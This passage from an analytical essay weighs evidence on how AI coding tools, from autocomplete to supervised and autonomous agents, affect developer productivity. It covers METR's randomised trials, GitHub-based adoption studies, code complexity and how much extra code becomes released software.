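The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. Together, that is about 15 minutes of a task that takes 119 minutes with AI, not counting time spent writing prompts.

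Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on nine. They warn that the subgroups were too small for firm conclusions.

Three of the five likely causes concern the setting. AI slowed developers more on kinds of task they already knew well, the projects were large and complex, and much of the relevant knowledge existed only in the developers' heads. One developer said the model lacked the information that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions. *Agentic Much?* describes a separate study that observed 19 Cursor users. Missing project knowledge was also the main obstacle there, and agents succeeded more often when users supplied it.

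Another likely cause is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and over half said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before throwing the result away and writing the code by hand.

The fifth likely cause is overconfidence. The developers apparently didn't notice when the AI was slowing them down. If they had, they should have lost little by having access to it, because they were free to ignore it.

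The six unlikely causes include outdated models, an unfamiliar editor and cheating. Lack of practice remains a possible cause. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience was faster with AI, perhaps partly because people who rely on AI get slower without it. The developers may also have done more work on each task with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of expected work, but this difference could be due to chance.

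The result does not necessarily contradict the savings of about a fifth in the earlier trials of completion and chat. Google's engineers, for instance, worked on code they had never seen, whereas METR's developers knew their projects about as well as anyone. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with substantial gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Felt speed and measured speed

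Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, AI increased their time by about 19%. Outside experts also wrongly expected a saving, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers generally knew which tasks would take longer. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which is hard to learn from experience because nobody does the same task both with and without AI under the same conditions.

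People sometimes underestimate the benefit, as the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' study did with Copilot, so researchers can't correct self-estimates by subtracting a fixed amount. The Anthropic staff who estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold may also have misjudged its effect.

AI may feel faster because it makes work easier. One developer in METR's trial said that working with AI took less effort, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, perhaps because they valued the ease or because they still believed it saved them time.

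### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. The projects were more varied than before, and some were smaller and younger. METR again randomised the tasks, but paid developers 50 dollars an hour instead of 150.

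| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

In the second result, the returning developers finished their tasks faster with AI. METR calls this "a speedup of -18%", but the minus sign means less time, not a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticises posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost to productivity. That figure covers only the ten returning developers, its interval includes zero, and METR does not trust it.

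The evidence that results changed between the trials is somewhat stronger than the evidence that AI saved time in the second. If the two estimates are independent, their intervals imply that the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31% (range 5% to 50%). But this compares all 16 original developers with the ten who agreed to return, and the pay and probably the mix of tasks had also changed. The comparison also doesn't show why AI became more useful. Both the models and the agents improved during 2025, and more open-source developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

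### Developers who would not work without AI

METR distrusts the follow-up mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

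Such choices can hide a large benefit. Suppose the online shop's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer keeps every task that AI speeds up out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. However, developers decided which tasks to hold back by how much time they expected AI to save, and in the first trial such expectations were badly wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to check whether AI saved more time on the tasks where developers expected it to. AI cut the time taken by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This suggests that the missing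 tasks would have shown larger savings, but TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it widened the gap, and gave no margins of error. Using deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%.

The first trial had this problem too, to some extent. The LessWrong participant recalled holding back important or daunting tasks from it for fear of having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the 19% figure also somewhat overstates the slowdown.

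Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose the shop's programmer takes 30 minutes to fix the delivery bug by hand. With an agent, she spends 10 minutes giving instructions and reviewing the fix, and works on another task during the 40 minutes the agent needs. The fix appears to take 67% longer with AI if she reports all 50 minutes, but 67% less time if she reports only her own 10. Developers told METR that they found such time hard to report.

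METR also found that some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further, saying the new data suggest "material acceleration". The intervals alone do not support that, so the claim depends on the developers' accounts and the argument that the tasks where AI helps most are missing from the data.

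The refusals show how highly some developers value AI, though METR thinks the lower pay probably contributed. They are weak evidence of how much developers value agents in particular, because working without AI in these trials also meant giving up chat and completion. A developer who refused might have been content with an AI that only gave good advice.

METR is considering several new designs, each with drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but would lose the realism that distinguished the first trial. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would also make them less likely to hold tasks back, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

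### Advisers compared with agents

A few smaller studies compare an agent with an adviser instead of with no AI, which is closer to the question about tool AI. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot worked for 40 minutes with it and 40 minutes with OpenHands, in random order. Most had several years of professional programming experience, but none had used a coding agent. Copilot served as the adviser in this study, offering completion and chat while the participants ran the code themselves. OpenHands, the agent, could edit files, run programs and search the web.

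Each participant did the same type of task with both tools. The types were fixing a bug in a large existing project, adding a feature to such a project, and collecting and analysing data from the web. Participants solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands, equivalent to 5 and 12 correct solutions among 20 participants. The difference was statistically significant.

For correct solutions, participants spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 with OpenHands. But the agent's own working time brought the OpenHands total to 27.9 minutes, so it saved attention but not elapsed time. One participant complained of "just kind of sitting there". A programmer benefits from the saved attention only if she has something else to do while the agent works. Gwern's economic claim predicts this kind of gain.

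The time comparison is weaker than the comparison of correct solutions. It covers only successful attempts, and nobody solved either data-analysis task with Copilot, so the two averages come from different mixes of people and tasks. Chen and colleagues also counted a participant's time with OpenHands only from when the agent stopped until it resumed work after the next message, so time spent checking the final result doesn't count unless the participant then wrote to the agent again.

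The recordings and logs show that participants with Copilot spent a good deal of time installing the right version of Python and other software before they could run anything. OpenHands did this by itself, and also ran and debugged the code. This supports the view that acting helps an AI finish more tasks within a time limit, though a participant with Copilot and a whole afternoon might have caught up.

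The models may explain part of the difference. OpenHands always ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while participants could choose it or three other models for Copilot's chat. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Participants found OpenHands less tiring and said it let them do things they could not have done before. But 55% understood Copilot's output better, and many would still have preferred to keep using Copilot.

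Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, compared two modes of Copilot in an experiment with 24 developers who were getting to know an existing project. Tasks took 61.7% less time on average with the agent mode than with the question-and-answer mode. The developers also rated their workload 57.4% lower with the agent mode, but their code was not significantly more correct. The time saving is much larger than Chen and colleagues found, and the pattern for correctness is the opposite, but both studies are so small that chance could have played a large part.

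In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent or a chatbot, both running GPT-4.1. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. But the chatbot was a deliberately poor adviser. It could not see the user's code, refused anything beyond help with syntax, and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, whereas even the ChatGPT of 2022 could write a whole function. The agent proposed edits for the user to accept or reject, much like Copilot Edits. The trial therefore shows the value of letting a model see the project and write the code, which an adviser could also do, but provides little evidence about autonomy.

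Students who had used the agent scored much lower when the researchers asked them about the code they had just submitted. All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their game with only the chatbot's help, and the agent group did not do much better than the others, despite starting from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who reviewed the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but they had also known more to begin with. A programmer who always has an agent may never need to extend the code by hand, but she still has to understand it well enough to review the next change.

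### Autonomy on its own

The three studies measured success differently, which is typical of the field. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on coding assistants. A typical study used five of them.

None of these trials randomly assigned professional developers to use the same recent model as either an adviser or an agent in their ordinary work. METR's trials used real work but compared AI with no AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) makes the same comparison, with two groups of robotics developers swapping between an agent and no AI over two days. *CentaurEval* (2025) comes closer, comparing four levels of interaction between people and AI with Claude Sonnet 4 as the common model, but it uses set tasks. Demirer and colleagues compare generations of tools in ordinary work, but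 without randomisation.

A trial to isolate the effect of autonomy would give every developer the same model with the same access to the project. Researchers would randomly assign each task to one of three conditions, in which the model only suggests steps, acts under supervision, or works alone until it has a pull request ready. They would record the total human time and how long the task took from start to finish. If times varied as much as in METR's first trial, the researchers would need about 1,100 tasks to reliably detect a 10% difference between two of these conditions.

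Developers would probably object less to such a trial, since none would have to work without AI. But those who now run several agents at once might refuse to go back to carrying out an adviser's suggestions by hand, in which case the trial would again miss the people who think they gain most from autonomy.

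## Comparing tool generations in GitHub records

GitHub keeps a dated record of every public commit and pull request, so researchers can follow far more developers than they could recruit for a trial and compare several generations of tools. But nobody assigned these developers their tools at random, so researchers have to estimate what each developer would have done without the tool, and that estimate depends heavily on which developers they choose for comparison.

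### Pairing adopters with developers from the year before

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot. They first dated each developer's adoption of each tool. For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription between June and December 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For supervised agents, they used the developer's first request to Copilot's agent mode or first commit of a CLAUDE.md file, which holds a project's instructions for Claude Code. Autonomous agents are easier to trace because Copilot's coding agent opens pull requests from its own account and Codex works on branches whose names begin with "codex/".

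The researchers then paired each adopter with a developer who had adopted none of these tools. People often take up a new tool just as they start a busy period, so the researchers chose controls who were busy too. A control had to have opened a pull request one year before the adoption date, or in that week for tools whose adoption dates came from Microsoft's records. From these candidates, they chose the one whose commits over the preceding 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's.

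The study used developers from 2024 as controls for two reasons. Many developers who showed no sign of using AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, which would hide part of the effect. Those who really didn't use it may have been less active developers, which would exaggerate the effect. Controls from 2024 largely avoid both problems, since agents had not yet reached the main products. The drawback is that the two groups worked in different years. If chat improved more during 2025 than it had during 2024, the adopters would have benefited from that too, and the method would attribute that gain to their agents.

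To compare people with very different habits, the researchers divided each person's weekly commits by that person's average over the 11 weeks before adoption. For each pair, the effect in a given week is then

effect = (adopter's commits ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (control's commits ÷ control's earlier average).

Suppose an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9, and her control goes from 5 to 5.5. The effect is 9/4 − 5.5/5 = 2.25 − 1.10 = 1.15, or 115%. The researchers average this over all pairs and rely mainly on weeks 21 to 30, because in the first weeks many people are just trying out the tool.

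The output of the two groups moved almost in parallel before adoption, which supports comparing them. However, some developers may have adopted a tool because they expected a busy half-year.

### Two tools without AI

Demirer and colleagues tested their method on two products that contain no AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, so it behaves the same way on every computer. Like Claude Code, Docker leaves a file with a standard name in the project, so the researchers could date its adoption the same way.

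Commits jumped in the first week after people adopted either product, by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker. Most of the increase faded within about five weeks. In weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro subscribers made 14% more commits than expected, which could be chance, and Docker users made 23% more. Docker itself may help developers, so Demirer and colleagues treat 23% as the most that the timing of adoption could add to their estimates. Subtracting it from the effect of supervised agents leaves 86%.

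The 36% estimate for autocomplete is less robust. GitHub Pro is the natural comparison, because the researchers dated both from subscriptions that began in 2022. The difference is 22 percentage points, but the test included only 1,183 GitHub Pro subscribers, so the 95% interval runs from about zero to 44. Demirer and colleagues consider the 36% estimate consistent with the randomised trials at three companies, but the interval from those trials is wide enough to fit almost any moderate gain.

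### Three steps of unequal size

By weeks 21 to 30, commits had risen 36% with autocomplete, a further 109% with supervised agents and a further 34% with autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues add these up to get a rise of about 180%, to 2.8 times the original output.

| Step | Year of adoption | Rise in commits | Share of total | Rise for the most active quarter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
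| Autocomplete | 2022 | 36% | 20% | 21% | 23% |
| Supervised agents | 2025 | 109% | 61% | 62% | 69% |
| Autonomous agents | 2025 | 34% | 19% | 7% | 8% |
| All three | | 179% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The steps come from different people, years and models, so they don't establish that advice produced a fifth of the benefit and action produced the rest. The autocomplete group used an early model in 2022, while the agent groups used much better ones in 2025. No group in the study used a 2025 model only for advice.

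The groups also differed in how active they were before adopting the tools, with autocomplete adopters averaging 18 commits a week and agent adopters fewer than 6. With every kind of tool, less active developers gained more. In the least active quarter, the three steps were 85%, 217% and 105%. Part of the apparent progress from autocomplete to agents may therefore come from agent adopters having been less active to begin with. The most active quarters of each group were more alike, averaging 20 to 24 commits a week. Supervised agents contributed most there too, but autonomous agents added little.

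All these figures are averages of individual percentages, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time developer. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 3 and another from 40 to 44, the average gain is 105%, but their combined total rises by only 15%. When Demirer and colleagues used numbers of commits instead, supervised agents raised output by 12% in the most active tenth of developers and by 25% in the next tenth.

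The agents' advantage is also smaller in raw numbers. Autocomplete adopters gained about 3.5 commits a week, nearly as many as Claude Code adopters (4.1) and more than users of Copilot's agent mode (1.2). These raw figures are less reliable, however. GitHub Pro subscribers gained 2.5 commits a week by the same measure, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Adding the percentages is also a simplification. If agent adopters already used autocomplete, their gains started from a higher level, so the steps should be multiplied. Output would then reach 1.36 × (1 + 1.09 + 0.34) = 3.3 times the original level. On a logarithmic scale, which suits multiplied gains, the three steps would account for 26%, 62% and 12% of the rise. The supervised agents' share, now 62%, hardly changes, so the larger uncertainty is about what caused the gain in that step.

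Commits are an imperfect measure, since a developer can split the same work into more of them. Demirer and colleagues found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption, which is evidence against such splitting. But agents tend to write wordier code, so a commit of the same length may contain less work.

### What the supervised step contains

The estimate for supervised agents is based on about 121,000 adoptions. In roughly four fifths of them, the researchers identified the developer by a first pull request from an autonomous agent. Most such developers also use supervised agents. In Microsoft's data, their use of supervised agents rises about fivefold when they adopt an autonomous agent. The researchers therefore credited the commits in agents' pull requests to autonomous agents, and the growth in all other commits to supervised agents.

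This rule can credit the wrong agent. If the online shop's programmer assigns the delivery bug to Copilot instead of fixing it herself, the commit counts toward the autonomous step instead of the supervised one. If she spends the freed hour writing another feature, that work counts toward the supervised step, even though using the autonomous agent freed the time. The autonomous estimate also has no control group. Nobody has commits from an autonomous agent before adopting one, so the estimate would be positive even if every such commit replaced one the developer would otherwise have made.

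The supervised effect on commits was 199% for Claude Code, 94% for Codex and 43% for Copilot's agent mode. Agent mode raised commits by little more than Copilot's autocomplete had in 2022, though agent-mode users may already have been getting help from autocomplete and chat. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether Claude Code was a better tool or attracted people with more to gain. They suggest that its command-line interface may appeal to more sophisticated programmers.

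Demirer and colleagues did not measure chat as a separate step, because people use many different chatbots and not only for code. If a developer was already more productive with chat before she adopted an agent, that gain is part of her earlier average and does not appear in the 179%. If she started using chat and an agent at the same time, the supervised step includes the effects of both. The 20% for autocomplete is therefore not an estimate of the effect of AI advice as a whole, because it excludes chat, the most capable advisory tool.

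The data also cover only public work. Microsoft's records show that public traces identified only 24% of the people who used Copilot's coding agent in November 2025. Those people did 73% of their work with the agent in public, so the data cover most of it, but the other users may have gained more or less than they did.

### What happened when the model improved

Demirer and colleagues also followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release and kept the same kind of agent while the model improved. Relative to the controls, their commits jumped at first, then declined and levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. The effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025.

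Practice could also raise the effect over time, though probably not so suddenly. For comparison, Demirer and colleagues looked at the earliest adopters of Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, a period when its model did not change significantly. These adopters' gains did not grow after the initial jump. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the growing effect of supervised agents came mainly from better models. They also cite a study of Cursor in which developers sent its agent 44% more messages per week after the releases of Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly for more complex tasks. That study measured how much people used the agent, which may not match how much they produced.

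The rise after Opus 4.5 is a good reason not to credit the whole supervised step to autonomy, because the same developers got more from the same kind of agent once it had a better model. The comparison is imperfect because only a few weeks of data follow the release, and developers may have supervised the new model less closely.

It also cannot show how much a chat assistant would have gained from Opus 4.5. A better model gives better advice, but it may improve an agent more, because the agent can also recover from its mistakes and stay on a task for longer. The model and the loop would then each make the other more valuable, and we could not divide the gain neatly between them.

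### Agents in projects that already used AI

Agarwal and colleagues looked more directly at what agents add to earlier AI tools. They studied projects instead of developers and dated adoption from the first pull request by an agent. Most of the projects adopted agents in spring and summer 2025, and each received at least ten pull requests from them. They compared each project's monthly output with that of projects that had been following a similar course but had no agents or had not adopted them yet.

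In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use, commits rose by 36%, with a 95% interval of 23% to 51%. In 117 projects where developers were already using AI editors, commits rose by 3%, with an interval from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. New lines of code rose by 77% in the first group and fell by 6% in the second, though the fall could be due to chance.

The pattern over time also differed. In projects that had not used AI before, commits more than doubled in the month of adoption, and the number of new lines of code was still well above normal six months later. In projects whose developers already used AI editors, commits rose by 16% to 28% in the first three months but fell to about 35% below the expected level by the sixth.

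Agarwal and colleagues suggest that AI editors had already delivered much of the available gain, so agents had less to add. This would support Karnofsky's view that tools can provide most of the benefit. But the projects with AI editors were also larger and more popular. The median one had 423 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and 740 pull requests, compared with 68 and 122 for the others. Larger projects probably review changes more carefully, and one contributor's agent makes less difference to their total.

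Checking for configuration files misses much earlier AI use, since a developer can use autocomplete or ChatGPT for years without creating one. The group behind the 36% figure may therefore include many projects that already used AI. In the other group, some developers may already have been running supervised agents, so the 3% may be a poor measure of what agents add to advice. This group is also small, with 117 adopters and only 73 control projects.

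### Two studies of Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default mode. *The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a summary on Cursor's own website, reports that companies already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after the change. The comparison group was companies that did not use Cursor during the period.

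This design has an important advantage because Cursor, rather than the developers, chose the date of the change. The developers already had completion and chat in Cursor, so the 39% is closer to what an agent adds to an adviser than any other estimate from company or GitHub records discussed here. This estimate conflicts with the 3% that Agarwal and colleagues found in projects with AI editors.

However, the models available in Cursor also improved. Cursor made the agent the default in February 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Cursor users could select. The comparison companies did not have Cursor, so any benefit its users got from better models would count towards the 39%. Cursor also has an interest in publicising a large gain.

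The average number of lines and files per pull request did not change significantly, according to Schulz, so the extra pull requests were not simply smaller. Some may have been less urgent, though. Examples of requests in the study include reorganising large files, adding documentation and drafting test plans, which LeadDev, a trade publication, describes as work that often stays in a team's backlog. Finishing such work has value, but perhaps less than completing an equal number of new features or urgent repairs.

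Sarkar also found that senior developers accepted the agent's code more often, while junior developers were more likely to accept code from Cursor's completion tool. Senior developers may give the agent better instructions or better-defined tasks, or they may judge its work more quickly.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found that Cursor's benefit was much shorter-lived. The study matched 806 open-source projects whose developers had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file. Developers in the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months.

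Cursor may not have caused all of that burst. He and colleagues matched projects on their activity over the previous six months, but a developer may add a configuration file because she is about to do a lot of work. Docker's first-week jump of 413% shows how large this effect can be. The same effect could explain part of the initial jump in Agarwal and colleagues' projects.

In mid-2024, Cursor introduced a feature that edited several files in response to a conversation. The agent followed in November 2024 and became the default in February 2025. He et al. repeated their analysis separately for projects that had adopted Cursor before and after these dates, and their main results did not change. Projects that adopted Cursor in August 2024 would have had their burst before the agent existed, so a tool that edits many files at once may be enough to produce the burst, even without running code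 or choosing its own next step.

### More complex code

Both groups of researchers also used a program called SonarQube to examine code quality. It flags likely faults and poor style, and scores how hard the code is to follow. Each condition or loop raises the score, and nested ones raise it more.

| Projects | Change in complexity | Change in warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor adopters (He and colleagues) | +41% | +30% |
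| Agent adopters without visible earlier AI (Agarwal and colleagues) | +35% | +18% |
| Agent adopters with AI editors (Agarwal and colleagues) | +43% | +19%, not significant |

The online shop's delivery bug shows how this can happen. The programmer would fix the checkout by changing "more than 50" to "50 or more". An agent might leave the old condition in place and add another one for orders of exactly 50 euros. All the tests would pass, but the code would be harder to follow, and a programmer who later raised the limit to 60 euros might miss the extra condition.

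Larger programs tend to be more complex, but both studies tried to account for growth. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the number of lines in each project, and He and colleagues still found an increase after accounting for changes in output. The amount of duplicated code did not change significantly in the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied, so the added complexity there probably did not come from copying.

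Reviewers may not notice the problem, because each change can look acceptable by itself. He et al. cite a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code. Sarkar's study found no significant change in how often companies reverted merged pull requests, and a slight fall in the rate of bug fixes. These results are consistent with the findings on complexity, because code can work correctly and still be hard to change.

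He and colleagues think the complexity also explains why Cursor's benefit disappeared. In a separate analysis, they found that each project's output fell after its own warnings and complexity had risen. They suggest that developers write more code at first, then slow down because the code is harder to work with. This is plausible, but two months is a short time for difficult code to cancel such a large gain. The end of a busy period, or of the developers' initial enthusiasm, may explain much of the decline.

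In Agarwal and colleagues' study, complexity was already significantly higher in projects with AI editors than in the control projects two months before the first agent pull request, so part of the 43% increase may come from the AI editors or from other differences between the projects. For Cursor, He and colleagues found a similar increase, including in projects that adopted it before the agent came out. The problem may therefore be how much AI code people accept, whichever kind of tool writes it.

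### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers followed | Comparison | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, supervised agents | Developers (about 121,000 adoptions) | Similar developers one year earlier | Commits +109% |
| Demirer and colleagues, autonomous agents | Developers (about 98,500 adoptions) | No control group | Commits +34% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, no visible earlier AI | 401 projects | 606 projects | Commits +36% |
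| Agarwal and colleagues, AI editors in use | 117 projects | 73 projects | Commits +3%, not significant |
| Sarkar, as summarised by Schulz | Companies already using Cursor | Companies without Cursor | Merged pull requests +39% |
| He and colleagues | 806 projects | 1,380 projects | Three to five times the lines in the first month, no gain after two months |

A developer's output can grow much faster than her project's. Suppose four people each make ten commits a week to the shop's code, and one of them doubles her output with an agent. The project's output grows by only 25%, or less if she spends some of the time she saves on other projects. Studies that follow projects should find smaller effects than studies that follow individual developers. He and colleagues cite an analysis of Copilot's internal data that found only 6.5% more accepted pull requests per project, compared with gains of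 21% to 56% in experiments with individual developers.

The two teams also average their results differently. Demirer and colleagues average percentage gains, so a few developers with very large increases can raise the result considerably. Agarwal and colleagues use logarithms, which reduce the influence of such cases. If one developer triples her output and another's stays the same, the average gain is 100% by the first method and 73% by the second.

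The control groups differed too. Agarwal and colleagues compared projects within the same period, when people on the control projects could also use AI without leaving a trace, which would make the estimated effect of agents too small. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by using controls from the year before, but their estimate includes any other improvement among adopters in 2025.

The studies also covered different models. Agarwal and colleagues' data end in November 2025, the month Opus 4.5 came out, and all the projects in He and colleagues' study had adopted Cursor by March 2025. Only Demirer and colleagues could observe the later rise in Claude Code's effect, so their higher estimates partly reflect better models.

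The most striking disagreement, between the 3% for projects with AI editors and the 109% for supervised agents, may not be real. If developers on those projects were already running supervised agents in their editors, the right comparison for the 3% is Demirer and colleagues' estimate for autonomous agents, which is 34% on average but only 7% for the most active developers. Those developers are probably more typical of large, busy projects, and the interval around the 3% easily includes 7%. Both results would then suggest that busy developers gained little from handing over whole tasks in 2025, once they had a supervised agent in the editor.

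## How much of the extra code becomes released software

Commits are only halfway between writing code and releasing it. A developer may commit twice as often without releasing more new versions. Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison at all six stages of production, again for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

### From lines to releases

The table shows the rise at each stage. It includes Docker, the product without AI that the researchers used to test their method.

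| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Supervised agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not reported |
| Docker (no AI) | 183% | 68% | 23% | 22% | 4% | 12% |

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% but releases by only 10%. Supervised agents had larger effects at every stage, but these also shrank closer to release, from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases. Autonomous agents raised pull requests more than they raised commits, probably because they open pull requests themselves.

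As with commits, the average depends heavily on people who had written very little before. Among the tenth of developers who had written the most lines, output fell by 3% after they adopted supervised agents. The tenth who had released software most often continued at about the same rate.

The researchers have no figure for autonomous agents because these agents cannot publish a release themselves and GitHub records releases for a whole project, so the agent's contribution could not be separated from the developer's. The agents may still have had an effect, and some of it may be included in the 20% for supervised agents. That figure is based on releases of any project the developer had recently committed to, and roughly three quarters of the developers it covers had adopted an autonomous agent.

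MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, summarised the results as up to 180% more coding activity but 30% more releases. The 30% is the sum of the figures for autocomplete and supervised agents, while the 180% also includes commits by autonomous agents. Excluding those, commits rose 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

Even the 30% is uncertain. Docker users had 12% more releases than expected, possibly because developers adopt new tools when they are about to release something. Subtracting Docker's effect from that of supervised agents leaves 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 18. This probably subtracts too much, since Docker may itself help people release software. But the evidence that AI tools raised the number of releases at all is fairly weak.

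The number of releases is also a crude measure of how much software reaches users. If the online shop publishes a new version every Friday, it will make 52 releases a year however much code its programmers write, though each release may contain more. Demirer and colleagues also had to exclude developers with no releases in the weeks before adoption, because a percentage change can't be calculated from zero. This left only about 12% of the supervised-agent adoptions and removed anyone whose first release came after adopting an agent.

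### The pass-through formula

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that each stage adds. If AI multiplies the output of one stage while human effort at the next stays the same, then

next-stage gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

- A is the factor by which output rises at the earlier stage.
- θ (theta) measures how much the next stage depends on that output. If θ is 0.75, a 1% rise in the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's output by about 0.75%.
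- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort at the next. Near 0 it can hardly do so at all, and above 1 enough code can make up for missing effort.
- ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ, used to simplify the formula.

The researchers chose the values of θ and σ that best fitted the results for autocomplete, because autocomplete helps directly only with writing lines. They found θ ≈ 0.75 and σ ≈ 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The 228% rise in lines means that A is 3.28, and the next-stage gain follows in three steps:

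1. 3.28^(−3) ≈ 0.028
2. 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 ≈ 0.271
3. 0.271^(−1/3) ≈ 1.55

The formula therefore predicts 55% more files, and the researchers observed 51%. Using each result as the next A gives 30% more commits (36% observed), 19% more pull requests (11% observed), 13% more projects (14% observed) and 9% more releases (10% observed).

If the amount of code grows without limit, A^(−3) approaches zero and the gain at the next stage approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. The 3.28-fold rise in lines therefore already achieves nearly all the gain that more code can bring. By the last stage, 3.28 times as many lines produces 9.1% more releases, while an unlimited number would produce 9.5% more.

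This resembles Amdahl's law, on which Gwern based his economic claim. If σ were 0.5, the limit would be 1/(1 − θ), the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law. The limit is lower at σ = 0.25 because code is then an even worse substitute for human effort.

Human effort is unlikely to stay fixed in practice. A programmer who saves an hour of typing can use it to review code or prepare a release, which would raise the limit. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and call the fitted values suggestive.

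### Does wordier code explain the shrinking gains?

If many of the extra lines only reflect the agents' wordier style, the 741% figure overstates the initial gain, so the gains may have shrunk less than they seem to have.

Demirer and colleagues accept that wordiness may affect the counts of lines and files, but reply that it does not inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases, and that the gains shrink between those stages too. They also argue that wordiness can't explain the results for autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. If developers committed or opened pull requests more often for the same work because agents made it easy, those counts would be too high, and the true gains would shrink even more.

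The first reply is convincing. Even without counting lines, the rise with supervised agents falls from 109% for commits to 20% for releases. The second is weaker, since a programmer can accept a suggestion because it works, even if it is long-winded. Docker writes no code for its users, yet their lines rose by 183%, so the line count reflects much besides useful AI code.

The estimate of σ is low largely because so much of the gain disappears between lines and files, so it would be higher if wordy code overstated the rise in lines. Suppose the number of useful lines rose only 1.8-fold with autocomplete. Then σ = 1 and θ = 0.7 would predict gains of 51%, 33%, 22%, 15% and 10% at the five later stages, close to what the researchers found. There is no upper limit when σ = 1, and even with θ kept at 0.75, the limit rises from 1.59 for σ = 0.25 to 4 for σ = 0.5 and 64 for σ = 0.75.

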